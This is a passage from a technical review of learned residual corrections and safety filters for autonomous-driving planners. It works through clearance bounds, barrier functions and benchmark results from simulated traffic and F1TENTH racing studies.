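- The calculation covers one planning cycle. It does not limit what happens after the planner runs again.

### What a one-metre limit allows in an ordinary lane

Liang and colleagues use limits of 1 metre and 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees). As an example, these can be applied to a car 1.9 metres wide and 4.8 metres long, centred in a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. The lane lines are 1.75 metres from the centre and the car's sides are 0.95 metres from it, which leaves 0.80 metres on each side.

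Now shift the car 1 metre to the left and turn it 0.2 radians to the left about its own centre. Its front left corner is 2.4 metres ahead of that centre and 0.95 metres to the left, so the corner's distance from the middle of the lane becomes

1 + 2.4 × sin(0.2) + 0.95 × cos(0.2) = 1 + 0.48 + 0.93 = 2.41 metres

The corner is now 0.66 metres over the line. The turn alone can move a corner by about 0.52 metres, so r in the clearance formula is about 1.5 metres. A developer who uses the 1-metre waypoint limit for r will overestimate the remaining clearance by about half a metre.

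To keep the car in its lane, the shift can be no larger than

1.75 − 2.4 × sin(turn) − 0.95 × cos(turn) − e

| Largest permitted turn | Largest shift with perfect tracking | Largest shift with 0.2 m tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rad | 0.34 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.1 rad | 0.56 m | 0.36 m |
| 0.05 rad | 0.68 m | 0.48 m |
| None | 0.80 m | 0.60 m |

These figures assume that the nominal plan is centred. If it runs 0.3 metres left of centre, the permitted shift to the left shrinks by 0.3 metres. A fixed bound therefore has to be small enough for the tightest place the car will drive through. Alternatively, the planner can recalculate the bound in every cycle from the available clearance. Next to the parked van, with 0.3 metres of clearance and 0.2 metres of tracking error, the bound would be only 0.1 metres, even for corrections that moved the car away from the van.

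### Drift over many planning cycles

A planner that runs ten times a second starts each plan from the car's current position, which includes the effect of earlier corrections. Suppose a correction can move the car by at most 0.1 metres per cycle and always moves it left by that amount, while the base planner continues parallel to the lane from wherever the car is. A car that starts 0.8 metres from the lane line reaches it after eight cycles, or 0.8 seconds, even though every correction stays within the limit.

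A base planner that steers back towards the centre reduces this drift. If it removes a fraction k of the offset in each cycle, then

new offset = (1 − k) × old offset + 0.1

and the offset settles at 0.1/k metres. With k at 0.1, it approaches 1 metre and the car crosses the line after about 1.6 seconds. The base planner has to remove at least an eighth of the offset per cycle to keep the car in its lane. The total drift therefore depends on the strength of the base planner's response as well as on the correction bound.

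In this example, the whole 0.1 metres takes effect within a tenth of a second. A correction that grows gradually along the plan makes the car drift more slowly. One that grows with the square of time and reaches 1 metre after four seconds amounts to a steady sideways acceleration of 0.125 m/s². If every new plan includes the same correction and the base planner never cancels the car's sideways motion, the car is 1 metre off course after four seconds and 4 metres off after eight.

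Measuring the correction from a fixed reference, such as the lane's centreline, would cap the sideways drift but would not solve the same problem with speed. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 70 metres ahead, and its base planner never brakes harder than 3 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 3), or 66.7 metres, so the car can still avoid the lorry. If a correction cancels the braking for two cycles, the car ends up only 6 centimetres ahead of where the base planner would have put it, but it is still going 20 m/s with 66 metres left. The car will now hit the lorry even if the correction is switched off at that moment and the base planner takes over.

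Guan and Li use the term "feasible set" for all the states from which a planner will keep the car safe at every future time. A car can be outside this set while still far from any obstacle, as the lorry example shows. To extend the clearance bound beyond one cycle, a developer has to show that every permitted correction leaves the car in a state from which the base planner can produce another safe plan. The next section covers control methods and safety filters that aim to guarantee this.

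### Why a good record for the base planner may not carry over

Developers often have extensive test results for a base planner and would like to use them to predict how safe the corrected planner will be. Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies (a policy is any rule for choosing actions), now known as the performance difference lemma:

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a)

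J is a policy's expected total reward, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, rather than following the old policy throughout. The average covers the states the new policy reaches and the actions it takes there, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

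For collisions, it is easier to use a version with a fixed number of steps, such as the one in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026). Let V(s) be the probability that the base planner, driving alone from state s, crashes before the trip ends. Let Q(s, a) be the same probability if the car first carries out the corrected command a for one step. Then

change in crash probability = sum over all steps of the average of Q(s, a) − V(s)

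To see why, suppose the corrected planner drives for some number of steps, then hands over to the base planner for the rest of the trip. Delaying the handover by one step changes the crash probability by Q − V, averaged over the states the car could be in by then. The sum of these changes over all steps is the total change in crash probability from driving the whole trip with corrections instead of with the base planner alone.

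Small increases in crash risk add up over a trip. At ten commands a second, a one-minute trip takes 600 commands. If each corrected command raises the crash probability by one in a million on average, the correction adds 0.06 percentage points to the trip's crash risk.

The average is over the states that the corrected car visits, and the base planner may never have driven in some of them. Suppose the base planner always stays near the centre of the lane, where each correction lowers the crash probability by one in a million. From tests in those states, we would predict that the crash risk per trip falls by 0.06 percentage points. But if the corrected car spends 5% of its time close to the kerb, where each correction raises the crash probability by 100 in a million, the crash risk per trip rises by about 0.24 percentage points.

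Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a "measure mismatch". According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, it is harmless when both policies lead to similar states, because one policy's values then give a good estimate of the other's performance. Sufficiently similar policies ensure this, but it is difficult to decide what counts as sufficiently similar.

Kakade and Langford analysed one kind of small change, in which the car follows a new policy at a random fraction α of steps and the old policy otherwise. They proved that

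J(mixed) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here A is the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, A = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees an improvement only when α is below about 0.0005, or one step in 1,900.

A learned correction usually adjusts every command slightly. In the formula, α measures only how often the new policy acts, so correcting every step gives α = 1 even if each correction moves the car just 1 centimetre. To guarantee safety for small adjustments, we must also assume that their effects are small. If no permitted correction can raise the crash probability by more than q in any state, the crash risk over a 600-step trip rises by at most 600q. With q at one in 100,000, that is 0.6 percentage points. The assumption must hold in every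 state, including those next to a kerb or another vehicle, where a few centimetres can decide whether the car hits something.

### How large should the bound be?

Two scenes from Liang and colleagues show that corrections of similar size can have opposite effects. In one, a correction of at most 7.9 centimetres brought a trajectory back onto the permitted road area and raised its score from 0 to 100. In the other, a correction of at most 11.4 centimetres pushed a trajectory off the road and cut its score from 98.7 to 0. Across their comparison, the correction worsened at least one of four safety-related scores in 64 scenes. A 10-centimetre limit would have allowed the first correction and reduced the second, but the same limit may not work as well in other scenes, where road edges and obstacles are at different distances.

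A tight bound keeps the corrected plan close to the nominal plan, even when the nominal plan is unsafe. Suppose the base planner fails to react to a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead and continues at 20 m/s. Stopping in time requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². A correction limited to 0.30 m/s² would reduce the speed at impact only to 18.8 m/s. A 1-metre limit on waypoint corrections would also be too tight, because a car braking hard enough to stop would be 20 metres behind its nominal position after four seconds.

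Choosing the wrong side of an obstacle is harder still to correct. For example, the nominal plan might pass a 1-metre-wide crate on the right with 0.5 metres to spare, although the lane beyond is closed on that side. To pass on the left with the same gap, a 1.9-metre-wide car would have to move 3.9 metres further left (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.9). If the model proposes this shift and a limiter reduces it to 1 metre, the car hits the crate, which both the nominal plan and the model's full proposal would have missed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounded correction cannot reliably repair a wrong route choice.

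Raising the limit to 4 metres would permit the manoeuvre, but it would no longer guarantee that the car stays in a 3.5-metre lane. The model could then move the car almost anywhere that a learned replacement could. Developers therefore have to choose between a bound that preserves the base planner's safety and one that lets the model fix the planner's serious mistakes.

An asymmetric bound avoids part of this dilemma. For example, it could allow 3 m/s² of extra braking but only 0.3 m/s² of extra acceleration, since failing to brake is usually the more dangerous mistake. The model could then stop for an obstacle that the base planner missed, but it could also brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

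Guan and Li restrict where the correction acts instead of how large it is. Their gate opens only when the car has left the original planner's feasible set but could still return to it safely, and it closes once the car is back. The correction can therefore be large when the original planner is heading for a crash and zero when that planner is safe. In simulations of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% compared with the original planner, a learned model. Their guarantee assumes that the system knows exactly which states belong to each set and how the car and traffic will move. In practice, neural networks estimate the sets, so an error could keep the gate closed when a correction is needed or open it when the original plan was safe.

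## Controllers and checks that can guarantee safety after the correction is added

The clearance bound covers one planning cycle. A guarantee for a whole drive needs a set of safe states that the car never leaves once inside, which control theorists call a forward invariant set. A base controller can create one by pulling the car back faster than the correction pushes it away. Alternatively, a safety filter can block any command that would take the car out of the set.

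### Averaging the learned and base commands

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, mix a learned policy with an existing controller:

final command = 1/(1 + λ) × learned command + λ/(1 + λ) × base command

A larger λ gives the base controller more influence. The same formula can be written as a correction:

final command = base command + (learned command − base command)/(1 + λ)

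In the car-following example, the base command is −0.60 m/s². If the learned policy outputs +0.40 m/s² and λ is 4, the final command is −0.60 + 1.00/5, or −0.40 m/s². This correction can be arbitrarily large unless something limits the learned command.

A larger λ makes training more consistent but can make the final controller worse. Reinforcement learning estimates improvements from a limited number of noisy trials, so two training runs can produce very different policies. Cheng, Verma and colleagues prove that mixing divides this variance by (1 + λ)², which is 25 when λ is 4.

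Averaging the two controllers' commands biases the car towards the base controller. If +0.40 m/s² is the best command and the policy learns to output exactly that, the car still executes −0.40, so 80% of the gap between the base command and the best one remains. In general, the remaining share is λ/(1 + λ). The paper's bias theorem does not strictly apply to this method, because its proof averages two probability distributions over commands, which describes a car that switches at random between the controllers.

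The stability result requires a particular kind of base, an H∞ controller, which engineers design to limit the effect of the worst disturbance. The proof treats the learned command's departure from the base command as one more disturbance. It shows that the system settles into a region around its target state and stays there. The radius of that region is

radius = (1/σ) × [2‖P‖C_D + 2‖PB‖C_π/(1 + λ)]

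Here σ measures the robustness of the base controller, C_D bounds the error in the vehicle model, and C_π bounds the difference between the learned and base commands. P comes from the design of the base controller, and B describes how commands affect the vehicle. Suppose model error contributes 0.2 metres to the radius, and the learned command contributes 1.5 metres when λ is 0. Raising λ to 4 shrinks the radius from 1.7 to 0.5 metres, but no value of λ can bring it below 0.2 metres.

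The theorem assumes that both limits hold and that the base controller can stabilise the system. It concerns distance from a target state, so it rules out collisions only if the whole region is free of obstacles. The group tested the theorem on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a base controller designed from a model whose mass and length values were about 60% wrong. The largest deviation during training shrank as λ increased, as the theorem predicts.

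### The car-following test

Cheng, Verma and colleagues tested the learned controller in a simulation based on recordings of eight cars that followed one another along an 8-mile stretch of single-lane public road. They divided the recordings into chains of five cars and then into ten-second episodes. The controller drove the fourth car in each chain. The other cars moved as recorded, so the car behind could not react to what the fourth car did.

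The crude base controller accelerated at 2.5 m/s², braked at 5 m/s² or did nothing, depending on the gaps to the cars in front and behind and their relative speeds. The reward penalised fuel use and any gap of 10 metres or less, with an extra penalty at 2 metres or less.

The group trained the controller six times at each of several values of λ. The mixed controller did best with λ at about 5, which gives the learned command a weight of one sixth. At that setting it earned more reward than either the base controller or reinforcement learning alone. With a low λ, the algorithm had too little data to learn a good policy, and with a high λ, it could not move far enough from the base controller.

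The group reported only the total reward, so these results do not show what happened to collisions. A controller could raise that total by saving fuel while following more closely. The stability theorem does not cover this test, because the base controller was not of the H∞ type.

The group also tested a rule that changes λ while the car drives. The rule raises λ when the learned estimate of future reward has just proved wrong, which shifts control towards the base controller in situations the policy has not learned well. It performed well in the car-following test, but it reacts one step late and cannot detect a danger that has not yet affected the reward.

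### A safety condition for every step

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned action to one from a controller based on a simplified physical model:

final action = learned action + model-based action

The safety envelope is a region of states inside the system's hard limits. A function V measures how close a state is to the edge of the envelope, from 0 at the target state to 1 at the edge. In the model, the base controller alone reduces V to at most αV in each step, where α is less than 1.

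The safety condition compares this prediction with what happens when the system carries out the combined action:

r = V(next state predicted for the base controller alone) − V(actual next state)

The theorem says that a system that starts inside the envelope stays there if r ≥ α − 1 at every step. The proof takes one line:

V(actual next state) ≤ αV(current state) + (1 − α) ≤ 1

In the lane-drift example from the previous section, the car may move up to 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane, so V is (offset/0.8)². If the base planner removes an eighth of the offset per cycle, α is (7/8)², or 0.77, and r must be at least −0.23. At the edge, the base planner would bring the car back to 0.7 metres, so the correction can push it outwards by at most 0.1 metres. At the centre of the lane, the condition permits a correction of 0.39 metres. The permitted correction therefore shrinks as the car nears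 the edge, unlike a fixed bound.

Cao and colleagues include r in the training reward, which makes the network more likely to meet the condition but does not ensure that it will. The guarantee holds only if the trained network meets the condition in every state the system reaches, and they acknowledge that testing this is not yet practical. A bound on the correction is easier to enforce because a limiter can apply it to any network output.

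The experiments used a cart-pole system and a four-legged robot, not a car. On the cart-pole, the model-based controller alone was unsafe because its simplified model did not match the real dynamics, so setting the correction to zero would not have made the system safe. The learned action helped keep the system safe, whereas in the usual argument a trusted base protects the system from an untrusted correction.

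### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can check the final command without relying on the network's training. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

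where η is between 0 and 1. With η at 0.1, the safety margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step. It can approach zero but never becomes negative.

Consider again the car that approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 3 m/s². A suitable barrier function is the distance left after an emergency stop:

h = distance to lorry − speed²/(2 × 3)

At 70 metres, h is 70 − 66.7, or 3.3 metres. If the filter runs ten times a second with η at 0.1, h must be at least 3.0 metres after the next step. Without braking, h would drop to 1.3 metres, so the car has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more.

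In the previous section, a correction that cancelled the braking for two cycles made a crash unavoidable. This filter would replace the first cancelled command with braking at 2.5 m/s². If the base planner is braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At 150 metres, h is 83 metres and the filter does not restrict the car's speed.

The filter's safety depends on the choice of h. If h were just the distance to the lorry, the same rule would let the car hold 20 m/s until it was 20 metres away, and the car would then hit the lorry at about 17 m/s even under full braking. The better formula works because full braking is always enough to stop h from falling, so the filter never calls for more braking than the car can produce.

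For complicated vehicles and surroundings, engineers rarely have such a simple formula. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains a network to estimate the part that depends on the robot's motion:

h = distance to obstacle − learned amount

The learned amount is never negative, so an error in the network cannot make the inside of a known obstacle count as safe. An error can still make the robot react too late. In the lorry example, the correct amount is 66.7 metres. If a network estimated 50 metres, the filter would treat a car 60 metres from the lorry as safe, although the car could no longer stop in time.

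A filter with a barrier function usually makes the smallest change to the proposed command that satisfies the barrier condition. When no available command satisfies it, the filter designed by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues allows a shortfall but gives it a very large penalty. If the shortfall never exceeds ε, the proof guarantees only that h stays above −ε/η. With a shortfall of 0.5 metres and η at 0.1, the car could end up 5 metres past the intended limit.

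The method also learns how the real system differs from its model and adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. A driver would care about the probability for the whole trip. If the 95% applied to each step separately and the errors were independent, the model's error would stay within the margin for all of 20 steps only 36% of the time. The proof no longer applies once the error exceeds the margin, although a crash does not necessarily follow. In tests on an inverted pendulum and simulated car following, the filtered controllers remained safe throughout training.

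### Checking the motion the car will execute

A plan whose waypoints avoid every obstacle can still cause a crash if the car cannot follow it. For example, stopping from 20 m/s within 40 metres requires braking at 5 m/s², so a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² would hit a queue just beyond that point.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, therefore apply their filter to a simulation of the car following the plan. Their base is DiffusionPlanner, a learned model that starts with a random trajectory and refines it over several steps. At each refinement step, the system

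1. uses a tracking controller to convert the waypoints into steering and acceleration;
2. simulates the resulting motion with a simple vehicle model;
3. reduces the speed wherever the barrier condition requires it, while leaving the steering unchanged;
4. returns the corrected trajectory to the learned model for further refinement.

The barrier function is the gap between the two vehicles minus a safety margin. To measure the gap, the system represents each vehicle as a line along its length with a fixed width around it. This shape fits a car better than a circle and causes less unnecessary braking in narrow spaces.

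Ku and Lyu tested the method on nuPlan with surrounding cars that follow the IDM. They first collected the 68 scenes, about 7% of a standard test set, in which DiffusionPlanner collided.

| Planner | Collision rate in these scenes |
|---|---|
| DiffusionPlanner alone | 100% |
| DiffusionPlanner with other safety methods | 74% to 89% |
| PC-Diffuser without the vehicle simulation | 21.3% |
| PC-Diffuser with the filter applied only at the end | 16.9% |
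| Complete PC-Diffuser | 10.3% |

The vehicle simulation halved the collision rate, which supports checking the executed motion. Applying the filter only at the end still prevented most of the collisions. The complete method took five times as long as DiffusionPlanner and produced two plans a second, compared with the usual ten.

The test included only scenes in which the original planner crashed, so it could not reveal crashes that the filter caused elsewhere. Ku and Lyu did not report a collision rate for the full test set, but the overall nuPlan score for that set rose from 0.83 to 0.88. In the 68 difficult scenes, the score rose from 0 to 0.59. These scenes make up 7% of the set, so they account for about 0.04 of the 0.05 improvement. The filter therefore seems to have done little harm in the other scenes, although the score also covers progress and comfort, so a few new collisions could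 go unnoticed.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The proof that a safe speed always exists relies on the car being able to choose a speed of zero, but a car travelling at 10 m/s would need to brake at 100 m/s² to stop within a tenth of a second. The proof also assumes that the gap stays constant when the car stops, which is false if the other vehicle is still moving towards it. The distance-only barrier for the lorry has the same weakness. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that converge on the vehicle from all sides, where no choice of speed would help.

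*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the path but leaves the target speed unchanged. A network estimates from camera and lidar data whether points on the path overlap an obstacle, and the system bends the path away from any overlap. It checks only the next 0.5 seconds of the path, or 10 metres at 20 m/s.

The proof by Qiu and colleagues covers an idealised version in which the system has the exact obstacle positions and the correction grows without limit as the plan nears completion. They acknowledge that the proof does not extend to the actual system, which uses learned estimates and finite steps.

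On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, BridgeGuard raised one learned planner's success rate from 58.2% to 74.1%, a gain of 35 routes. A stronger planner's rate rose from 75.0% to 76.4%, a gain of three routes. In a separate experiment with the same settings, the stronger planner averaged 75.2%, so its improvement may be due to chance. The group did not report collision rates.

### Prediction errors and unseen obstacles

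All these guarantees depend on a model of the world. If the lorry in the braking example is 65 metres away but the sensors place it at 70, the filter calculates a margin of 3.3 metres. The true margin is −1.7 metres, so even full braking is too late. Engineers can subtract the largest expected sensor error from h, but then the car brakes earlier even when the sensors are right.

Moving traffic adds prediction errors. PC-Diffuser takes its forecasts of other vehicles from the same learned model that plans the car's trajectory. It also uses these forecasts to decide which vehicles to check. If the model wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will turn away, the filter may not check that car. Ku and Lyu note that the method has limited ability to anticipate how human drivers will react.

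An obstacle that the sensors miss does not appear in any barrier function, so the filter permits a path through it. The stability region of Cheng, Verma and colleagues and the safety envelope of Cao and colleagues have a similar limitation. They describe how far a system can stray from its target state, and an unseen obstacle may lie inside that region. A limit on model error covers effects such as extra weight or a slippery surface, but not a pedestrian the software has failed to detect.

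### Whether the base planner or the filter protects the car

In control regularization, the guarantee comes from the base controller. There is no stable region without a robust controller to bring the system back, so the guarantee does not carry over if a learned controller replaces it. In physics-regulated learning, the model-based part defines the envelope, but the combined model-based and learned action has to keep the system inside it, so the protection depends on both parts.

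The safety proof for a barrier filter does not depend on how the proposed command was produced. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues describe their guarantee as holding "regardless of the RL algorithm used". The same filter can check a rule-based plan, a corrected plan or the output of a learned replacement, with the same guarantee.

In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) tested a filter behind a learned planner that had no rule-based plan to correct and was deliberately left undertrained. The planner often hit the edges of the road without the filter but never did with it. The filter must be given the location of the road edges, and it does not consider other traffic.

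A base planner may still be useful behind a filter. If its plans are usually safe, the filter intervenes less often and the car drives more smoothly. When the filter fails, for example because of an undetected obstacle, the car depends on the quality of the plan. But a learned replacement that drives well offers the same advantages, so the choice between them depends on test results rather than the filter's proof.

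Some filters also need a fallback controller that can always bring the car to safety. A rule-based planner can fill that role, as it does on some real vehicles. A developer could also have a learned planner produce the nominal plan, without any correction, and keep the rule-based planner only as the fallback.

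## Experiments on race tracks and in simulated traffic

Most tests of corrections trained by reinforcement learning take place in simulators, where researchers can crash a car thousands of times without damaging a real one. Racing is a popular setting, usually with simulated F1TENTH (now Roboracer) cars, which are one-tenth-scale remote-controlled cars with a lidar scanner. The results conflict. In one racing study, a correction prevented almost 99% of the base planner's overtaking crashes, but in another by the same group, corrected cars hit walls that the base controller had always avoided.

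### Early racing studies

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Learning the Subsystem of Local Planning for Autonomous Racing*, used a learned correction to add obstacle avoidance to a base controller that only followed a planned path. A network adjusted the controller's steering to take the car around obstacles, without needing a map of where they were. The base controller alone would hit any obstacle on its path, so a correction can hardly make that problem worse.

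Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) started from a better base, a potential-field planner that steers away from every point the lidar detects. *Residual Policy Learning for Vehicle Control of Autonomous Racing Cars* (Trumpp, Hoornaert and Caccamo, 2023) reports that, on five simulated tracks, this system needed less training data than a learned controller that replaced the planner, but had to be trained separately for each track.

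Trumpp and colleagues wanted a correction that would also work on unfamiliar tracks. They added it to a pure-pursuit controller, which steers along an arc towards a point a fixed distance ahead on a precomputed racing line. For safety, they limited the correction to 0.05 radians of steering (about 3 degrees) and 1 m/s of speed. They trained it on nine simulated tracks and tested it on those and three others. Lap times fell by 4.55% on average, and by 2.4% to 5.2% on the three unfamiliar tracks.

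The network used its speed allowance mainly to go faster. It added close to 1 m/s for most of the lap and slowed the car only occasionally, for instance just before the tightest point of a bend. On the two tracks analysed in detail, the largest slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, rose from 0.27 to 0.43 radians (15 to 25 degrees). The corrected car was therefore closer to losing its grip.

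The steering limit also allowed substantial corrections. The car has only 0.33 metres between its axles, so at 5 m/s an extra 0.05 radians of steering adds about 3.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly half of what the simulated tyres can provide.

The group states that the correction caused no collisions, but gives no crash rate for either controller. It measured lap times over six laps per track, or 72 laps in total. Even if the corrected car completed all 72 without a crash, its true crash rate could be about 4% per lap.

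### RaceMOP and overtaking

In *RaceMOP*, Trumpp and colleagues added opponents. The base planner uses a potential field, with nearby lidar points as obstacles and a distant gap as the goal. It slows the car when the gap is close, because there may not be enough room to pass.

The base planner plans each path as if everything else on the track were standing still. This is a weakness when overtaking, because an opponent on the outside of a bend may cut across to the inside a second later. The learned correction receives the current lidar scan and six earlier ones, covering about a third of a second, so it can detect how an opponent is moving.

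The group trained the correction on eight tracks for 30 million steps, about a week of simulated driving. They repeated the training five times and tested each network in 30 runs per track, with up to two laps per run. Nine opponents followed a fixed racing line at 75% of its planned speed and never reacted to the car behind. The overtaking crash rate is the number of crashes while overtaking divided by the number of crashes and successful passes combined.

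| Measure | Base planner | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per overtaking attempt, eight training tracks | 23.55% | 0.33% |
| Crashes per overtaking attempt, four unseen tracks | 26.21% | 0.42% |
| Wall crashes per kilometre, training tracks | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wall crashes per kilometre, unseen tracks | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average lap time, training tracks | 57.4 s | 52.4 s |
| Average lap time, unseen tracks | 53.9 s | 49.9 s |

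The corrected car was faster and much safer when overtaking. The base planner's crash rate ranged from 12.5% to 35.6% across the twelve tracks, while the corrected planner's never exceeded 0.81%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. On the Budapest track, for example, the correction reduced the crash rate from 22.47% to 0.4%, and a rate of 22.47% means there were at least 89 attempts and 20 crashes with the base planner.

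The base planner's crash rate was not unusually high for a simple rule-based method. In the same study, a disparity extender, which also steers towards gaps in the lidar scan, crashed in 23.68% of overtaking attempts on the unseen tracks.

The corrected car typically approached a bend fast, braked if the opponent cut the corner, and accelerated past when a gap opened. In one of the remaining crashes, it started to pass before the opponent cut the corner and was too slow to finish passing. When the group raised the opponents' speed from 75% to 85% of the planned speed, the crash rate on the training tracks rose from 0.33% to 0.86%. The car sometimes tried to pass with too small a speed advantage.

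How the group combined the two commands also affected the crash rate. With a clipped sum instead of the truncated Gaussian, the crash rate on the training tracks was eight times as high, at 2.65%, although lap times were almost the same. The clipped version still crashed 89% less often than the base planner, so most of the improvement came from the correction itself.

The study did not include a network trained from scratch to drive without the base planner, so it cannot show whether the base planner was necessary. It also tested only against opponents that never defend their position. A driver who moved across to block a pass would create situations that did not occur in training.

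### Removing the base controller during training

In their 2026 study, Trumpp and colleagues started from a much safer base, the Stanley controller, named after the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. It follows a precomputed racing line, steering according to the car's distance from the line and the angle between the car's heading and the line. They tuned it to avoid collisions on all the training tracks, where the walls were the only obstacles.

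Their method, attenuated residual policy optimization, starts with an ordinary correction and gradually removes the base controller:

centre of the command distribution = (1 − α) × base command + network output

The factor α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first quarter of training. Suppose the base command is a steering value of 0.4, which is also the best command. At the start, the network can output zero. When α reaches 0.5, the base contributes only 0.2 and the network has to supply the other 0.2. When α reaches 1, the network has to output the full 0.4, so the finished system is a learned replacement.

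Each increase in α changes how the car drives, even if the network has not changed. The group therefore collects driving data with the old α and applies the new value only in the next training update, which can adjust the network to make up for the base controller's smaller share. Training was less stable without this step.

The group compared the method with an ordinary correction, with reinforcement learning from scratch, and with the Stanley controller alone. Each race lasted five laps. After a crash, the simulator put the car back on the centreline and added five seconds to its time. Each learned method drove 250 laps per track (five laps from each of ten starting positions for each of five training runs), and the Stanley controller drove 50. The table shows collisions per lap on the six tracks not used for training.

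| Unseen track | Stanley base | Ordinary correction | Learning from scratch | Attenuated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Istanbul | 0.00 | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Madrid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Seoul | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toronto | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Munich | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

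Istanbul accounts for 93% of the ordinary correction's average collision rate on the six unseen tracks, and Munich accounts for all of the average for learning from scratch. Without Istanbul, the correction would have the lower average, with 0.02 collisions per lap compared with 0.08 for learning from scratch. The correction also had the lower rate on the 15 training tracks, at 0.01 compared with 0.04. Six unseen tracks are therefore too few to decide which of the two is safer on unfamiliar tracks. The comparison with the base controller, Stanley, is more consistent, because the correction did not have a lower collision rate than Stanley on any unseen track.

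The Istanbul crashes also account for most of the extra time the corrected car took there. It finished the five laps in 86.4 seconds, compared with 52.3 for Stanley alone. At 1.24 crashes per lap, the penalties add up to 31 seconds.

The group does not explain what went wrong on this track. Higher top speed is an unlikely cause, because the corrected car reached 5.30 m/s and the base controller 5.32. A possible cause is that the network did not receive the base controller's current command. Stanley follows a racing line on a map, while the group lists its network's inputs as lidar scans, the car's speed and rate of turn, and earlier commands. If the ordinary correction had the same inputs, it had to infer the base command from the shape of the track, and those inferences could be wrong on an unfamiliar track.

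Trumpp and colleagues noted in 2023 that a correction network needs to receive the base command or be able to infer it from its other inputs. Their network at the time received the command directly. In *RaceMOP*, the network uses the same lidar scan as the base planner, so it has most of what it needs to infer the command.

The attenuated method was the fastest on the unseen tracks, averaging 47.1 seconds per race compared with 53.7 for Stanley. It also had no recorded collisions, but the figures are rounded, so 0.00 could still mean one crash in the 250 laps on each track.

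A simpler method matched its collision record. The group also trained a network from scratch with an extra training signal that rewarded it for reproducing the base controller's commands. This network averaged 0.00 collisions per lap on the unseen tracks. A network that first imitated recordings of the Stanley controller and then improved by reinforcement learning averaged 0.06. In these tests, a safe base controller was useful for training even when it was not part of the finished system.

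Without the base, the clearance bound also no longer applies, so that source of assurance is lost. Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces a "non-verifiable neural policy".

### Crashes during training and tests on model cars

The 2026 study supports the argument that a base controller makes exploration safer. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, or about 17 hours of simulated driving. The ordinary correction and the attenuated method each led to fewer than 1,500 crashes in that time, while learning from scratch led to substantially more.

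The group also tried the attenuated method with a slower base controller, follow-the-gap, which steers towards the largest opening in the lidar scan. This version crashed fewer than 500 times. The group suggests the Stanley version crashed more because it was already driving faster while it explored.

These crash counts would still be unacceptable outside a simulator. Over 17 hours, 1,500 crashes is about one every 40 seconds, and 500 is about one every two minutes. Imitating the base controller before reinforcement learning also prevented many of the early crashes, so developers can get part of the benefit without a learned correction.

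The group then ran the trained networks on a real one-tenth-scale car at its own track in Munich, without further training on real driving. Over five laps, the follow-the-gap controller took 40.2 seconds, the network trained from scratch took 34.4 and the attenuated network took 30.5. Additional simulated training on a map of this track reduced the attenuated network's time to 28.1 seconds. When the group placed two obstacles on the track, the attenuated network steered smoothly around them.

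The group did not run the Stanley controller or the ordinary correction on the real car, so these tests do not compare a base controller with its corrected version. The group reports finishing times but no collision rates. For each learned method, they used the network from the best of the five training runs. The best network trained from scratch finished the simulated Munich race in 31.2 seconds, while the average for all five was 41.9, so the real-car result may make learning from scratch look more reliable than it is.

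### Corrections in simulated traffic

Driving in traffic differs from racing because the car has to follow traffic rules and share the road with vehicles it isn't racing. Researchers have also tested corrections for this kind of driving, but their results provide less information about collisions.

*Task-Driven Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents Curriculum Residual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (CR-HRL), a system for overtaking in city traffic. A rule-based planner guides the car and a network adds a learned correction. The developers train the network in three stages of increasing difficulty, so that it can reuse what it learned in easier traffic. They report that CR-HRL is more efficient and makes better decisions than rule-based planners and ordinary reinforcement learning. They also tested it on real vehicles. The abstract gives no collision rate for the planner, with or without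 the correction.

*Robust Driving Across Scenarios via Multi-residual Task Learning* applies a similar idea to many kinds of traffic. Conventional control handles the part of each scenario it can solve well, and learned terms handle the rest. The aim is a single controller that also works where conventional control alone does badly.

Sheng and colleagues tested their corrected speed controller in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They used three roads:

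- a ring road with 22 cars, one of them automated;
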